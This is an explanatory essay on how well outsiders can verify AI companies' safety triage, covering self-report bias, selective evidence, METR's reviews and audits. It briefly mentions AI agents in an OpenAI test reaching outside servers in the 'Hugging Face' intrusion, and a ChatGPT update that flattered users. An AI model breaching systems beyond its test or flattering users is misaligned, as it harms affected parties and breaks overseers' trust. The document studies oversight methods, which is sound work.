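Almost everything outsiders know about safety triage comes from people describing their own work or from documents that somebody chose to release. Researchers haven't checked AI staff's accounts of triage against company records, but they have done so for other software work and found that developers can be badly wrong about what they do.

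### What developers believed and what the logs showed

Beller, Gousios and colleagues (2019), in *Developer Testing in the IDE*, asked programmers how they split their time between testing and writing the product itself, then logged their work through a plug-in in their code editors. The logs covered 2,443 programmers over two and a half years, though not all of them answered the survey. On average, those who did expected to spend about half their time on tests, but the logged figure was 28%. Students spent 9% of their time testing and overestimated it threefold.

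Part of that gap may come from the method. The survey's slider started at 50%, and although people had to move it before continuing, some may not have moved it far. The plug-in also recorded only work inside the editor, so it missed manual testing, which a programmer could fairly count as testing. But people who install a tool that tracks their testing are probably keener on testing than most, and they knew they were being recorded. Beller and colleagues think 28% is still too high for developers in general.

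Like testing, safety work is widely approved of but adds no features. A manager who honestly estimates that a team spends a third of its time on safety could be off by a similar factor to estimates of time spent on testing.

The evaluator METR tested whether developers could judge how AI affected their speed. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 experienced developers to complete 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip determined whether a developer could use AI on each task. The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks with AI actually took 19% longer.

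The developers also reported their own working times in this trial, task by task, usually while recording their screens. Their reports of how long they had just spent on a task were accurate enough for the researchers to use. But they misjudged how much difference AI had made, because that required imagining how long the same work would have taken without it.

Interviewers who study safety work often ask hypothetical questions, such as "Would the fix have shipped if the launch had been a month later?" These are harder to answer than factual questions such as "How many known problems did your team postpone at the last launch?", because someone could look up the answer to a factual question.

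The 19% slowdown applies to early-2025 tools and is out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers. The ten returning developers finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits 4% faster, though either result could be due to chance. METR thinks the real gain was larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

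*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. It measures a company's progress, not one programmer's speed, so it can't be compared directly with the 2025 figure.

People's own estimates remain hard to check. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported smaller gains in the value of their work, of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and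 concluded that both had overstated the gain.

### How honest people give wrong answers

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. A product manager may overstate how carefully the team reviewed a launch. Responsible AI staff may say that they saw the danger and their bosses ignored it, which also flatters the speaker. Anonymity only partly reduces this bias, because interviewees may still want to look good to the interviewer.

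People remember events less accurately as time passes, and hindsight can make past warnings seem clearer than they were. This may have happened with employees' accounts of the update that made ChatGPT flatter users. Written records help. Beller and colleagues cite research in which people's time estimates became quite accurate when they could see how their past estimates had turned out.

Selective participation means that people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. METR received survey replies from only about 2% of the people it emailed. Selection can also affect experiments. METR found that developers in one of its experiments held back the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

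### The people who turned Ali and colleagues down

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* shows how hard it is to judge this bias in studies of AI staff. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 of the more than 150 people they contacted. Many of the others declined because of confidentiality agreements, advice from company lawyers or privacy concerns, and some gave no reason. Four of the 25 refused to be recorded because they thought a recording could endanger their jobs, so the interviewer took notes.

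These refusals could make companies look better than they are, because the worst stories will be missing if the companies with the most to hide have the strictest confidentiality agreements and the most cautious lawyers. The way the researchers recruited people could also make companies look worse than they are. The researchers said they were interested in barriers to AI ethics work, and someone whose fixes usually ship has little reason to spend an hour discussing barriers. Interviewees also referred the researchers to other people, who may have shared their frustrations.

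Suppose Ali and colleagues had contacted exactly 150 people, and 20 (an invented figure) of the 25 interviewees had seen a safety fix set aside to meet a launch date.

| Assumption about the other 125 people | Total who had seen it happen | Share of all 150 |
|---|---|---|
| None had seen it | 20 | 13% |
| They had seen it as often as the interviewees | 120 | 80% |
| All had seen it | 145 | 97% |

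The interviews alone can't narrow this range, so they are poor evidence of how often launches displace safety fixes. They are much better evidence that it happens and of how it happens, which is what the researchers set out to learn. One engineer's detailed account of a product manager refusing a fix is just as informative even if someone else declined to be interviewed.

Other interview studies have reported the same obstacles, but their agreement is only somewhat reassuring. They could all share the same bias if confidentiality agreements keep the same kinds of people from speaking each time.

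### Who chose the evidence

Leaks, court cases and company reports have a different selection problem, since somebody with an interest in the outcome usually decides what outsiders see.

| Evidence | Who chose the material | Who could check it | What it tends to omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked messages | The leaker, then a journalist | The journalist, if shown the originals | Replies and context that weaken the story |
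| Complaint in a lawsuit | The plaintiff's lawyers | The defendant, but no court has yet tested it | Facts that help the defendant |
| Internal documents filed in court | The side that files them | The other side and the judge | Documents that either side prefers not to use |
| Sworn testimony | Lawyers, through their questions | Opposing lawyers, by cross-examination | Subjects that neither side raises |
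| Company postmortem | The company | Only people the company lets in | Individuals' reasoning, and failures that stayed private |

The best evidence of whether staff knew about a flaw before a launch is a message written before the launch, from a set of records the company did not select. Court filings come closest, because if one side quotes an exchange misleadingly, the other can produce the rest. In the New Mexico case, Meta accused the state of cherry-picking, though Meta had also resisted handing over all its chatbot records. Leaked messages are slightly weaker evidence because, although they were also written at the time, the company may not want to publish the rest of a thread even when doing so would help.

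The threat of a perjury charge discourages witnesses from lying under oath, but they may still misremember events or repeat what colleagues told them. Cross-examination tests a claim only if the lawyers ask about it. Rosie Campbell testified about Microsoft's test in India, but the reported cross-examination was about OpenAI's need for computing power.

A company's postmortem deserves more trust than most testimony when it admits something embarrassing that the company wasn't forced to reveal, and less when it defends the company's motives. Outside checks help mainly with technical facts. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says it engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. A security firm can confirm which server an agent reached, but it can't easily confirm why an engineer let a test continue.

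Anonymous recollections after a scandal are weaker still, unless several people with first-hand knowledge independently give the same details. An untested legal complaint is the weakest source because its purpose is to win a case, though its claims may prove correct.

This order suits questions about a single decision. None of these sources shows how often companies make bad decisions, because leaks, lawsuits and postmortems usually come after something has gone wrong. Even a mediocre survey of every launch in a year would answer that question better than many leaked messages about a single launch.

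### A company's figures checked by an outsider

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report used a staff survey to help argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey was too small, offered too few answer choices and had poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's staff surveys for new models around that time had fewer than 20 respondents, so a single answer could move a result by more than five percentage points.

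METR thought the report itself did not establish that the risk was very low, but it still agreed with that conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

A second example is the wording of Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just under two, with a note that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator.

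METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to the threshold. Only someone with access to the private version could have noticed the difference in wording.

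### Six days at OpenAI

Outside investigators have limits too. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee spent six days on site at OpenAI instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data.

OpenAI set the period that Wijk and colleagues could examine, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. All seven concerned the models and the test they were taking, not how staff had responded to alerts. OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were also out of scope, and Wijk and colleagues did not see or verify OpenAI's report before publication.

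The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access that METR had said a thorough investigation would need. What the three investigators got was narrower:

| What METR said investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model, which OpenAI said was closed to its own researchers too |
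| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | How the behaviour arose in training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days |

The transcripts were so long that the investigators had AI agents read most of them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice.

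OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of its scope and terms. The investigators kept the right to say whether anything important had been removed, and they wrote that nothing had been beyond the removals they noted. OpenAI also commented on drafts, which led to corrections and to changes in emphasis and tone.

METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 in free computing credits. It acknowledged that it needs good relations with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. METR said this pressure had affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but that it stood by its conclusions. An evaluator that volunteers such a weakness is easier to trust, but a less candid one would face the same pressure.

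The investigators used one good method that would suit a study of triage. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they received a larger set, they drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each came from. From this they estimated that their set covered well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor could likewise draw 100 user complaints about a chatbot at random and check how many had reached the company's list of safety problems.

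More time on site doesn't guarantee that the public sees more. METR spent 11 weeks on its study of Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

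### Records made at the time

Researchers could use a company's issue tracker to count how many problems marked "fix later" were ever fixed and how often someone lowered a problem's priority before a launch, which they can't do from interviews. Epoch AI has used similar records to study productivity, estimating engineers' daily output from the dates of code changes in OpenAI's public Codex repository. This method doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it does rely on AI models to judge how long each change would have taken an unaided engineer.

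Trackers contain only what people enter, so the testers' doubts about ChatGPT in April 2025 might not have been recorded in one. Staff who know outsiders will read the tracker may also move awkward discussions elsewhere or give problems milder labels.

A decision log would cover part of that gap. At each launch meeting, someone would write down every known problem, what the team decided, who decided it and why, before anyone knew how the launch would turn out. On launch day, the company could publish the log's cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file that would change if anyone edited even one word. The company could then keep the log secret for years and still prove that nobody had rewritten it since launch day. The hash would not prove that the log was complete, so an investigator would still need to ask staff what was missing.

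### Questions that hide the answer

Employees may not believe an employer who promises that a survey is anonymous. Randomized response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, gives them some protection even if a manager reads every answer.

In a common version, each person privately rolls a die before answering a question such as "In the past year, did your team ship a serious safety problem without recording it?" Anyone who rolls a one says yes, and anyone who rolls a six says no, whatever the truth. Everyone else answers honestly. If p is the true share of people who have seen this happen, the expected share of yes answers is

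1/6 + (4/6) × p

Suppose that 110 of 300 employees say yes, which is 36.7%. After correcting for the die, the estimated share whose true answer is yes is 30%. Nobody can tell which of the 110 said yes only because of the die.

The protection makes the estimate less precise. The margin of error here is about eight percentage points either way, against five if all 300 had answered a direct question honestly, so the company would need about two and a half times as many people to match that precision. The protection is also incomplete, because with these figures someone who says yes has a 68% chance of having seen such a problem, compared with 30% for a random employee. Forcing more of the answers would hide people better but make the estimate of p even less precise.

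Another technique, which doesn't need dice, shows half the staff four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus the sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many are true. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30% of staff have seen the problem. Neither method helps with people who don't respond, and neither works in a team of five.

### Audits

An auditor with enough access could combine the records with confidential interviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors read governance records and interview staff to examine how companies make safety decisions, as well as testing their models. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the companies, and people moving between auditors and AI companies would have to wait before starting work. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations, including METR and Apollo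 Research, that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in the proposal's success.

The paper sets out four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and still relies heavily on what the company says. The second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading companies, involves more private information and less trust. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level. Neither of the top two levels is feasible yet, so for now even a good audit will rest partly on the company's word.

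On December 3, 2026, the White House said that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The commitment is voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, so they are choosing auditors before those standards exist.

How much these audits reveal about triage will depend on who picks the cases. An auditor who reads only written policies can confirm that a company has a procedure, but not whether engineers follow it. An auditor who draws a random sample of postponed safety problems, reads the discussion of each and talks to the person who reported it would have better evidence than any interview study or leak has provided so far.

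An audit can also have little effect on the company. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. A second audit should start by checking what the company did about the first.
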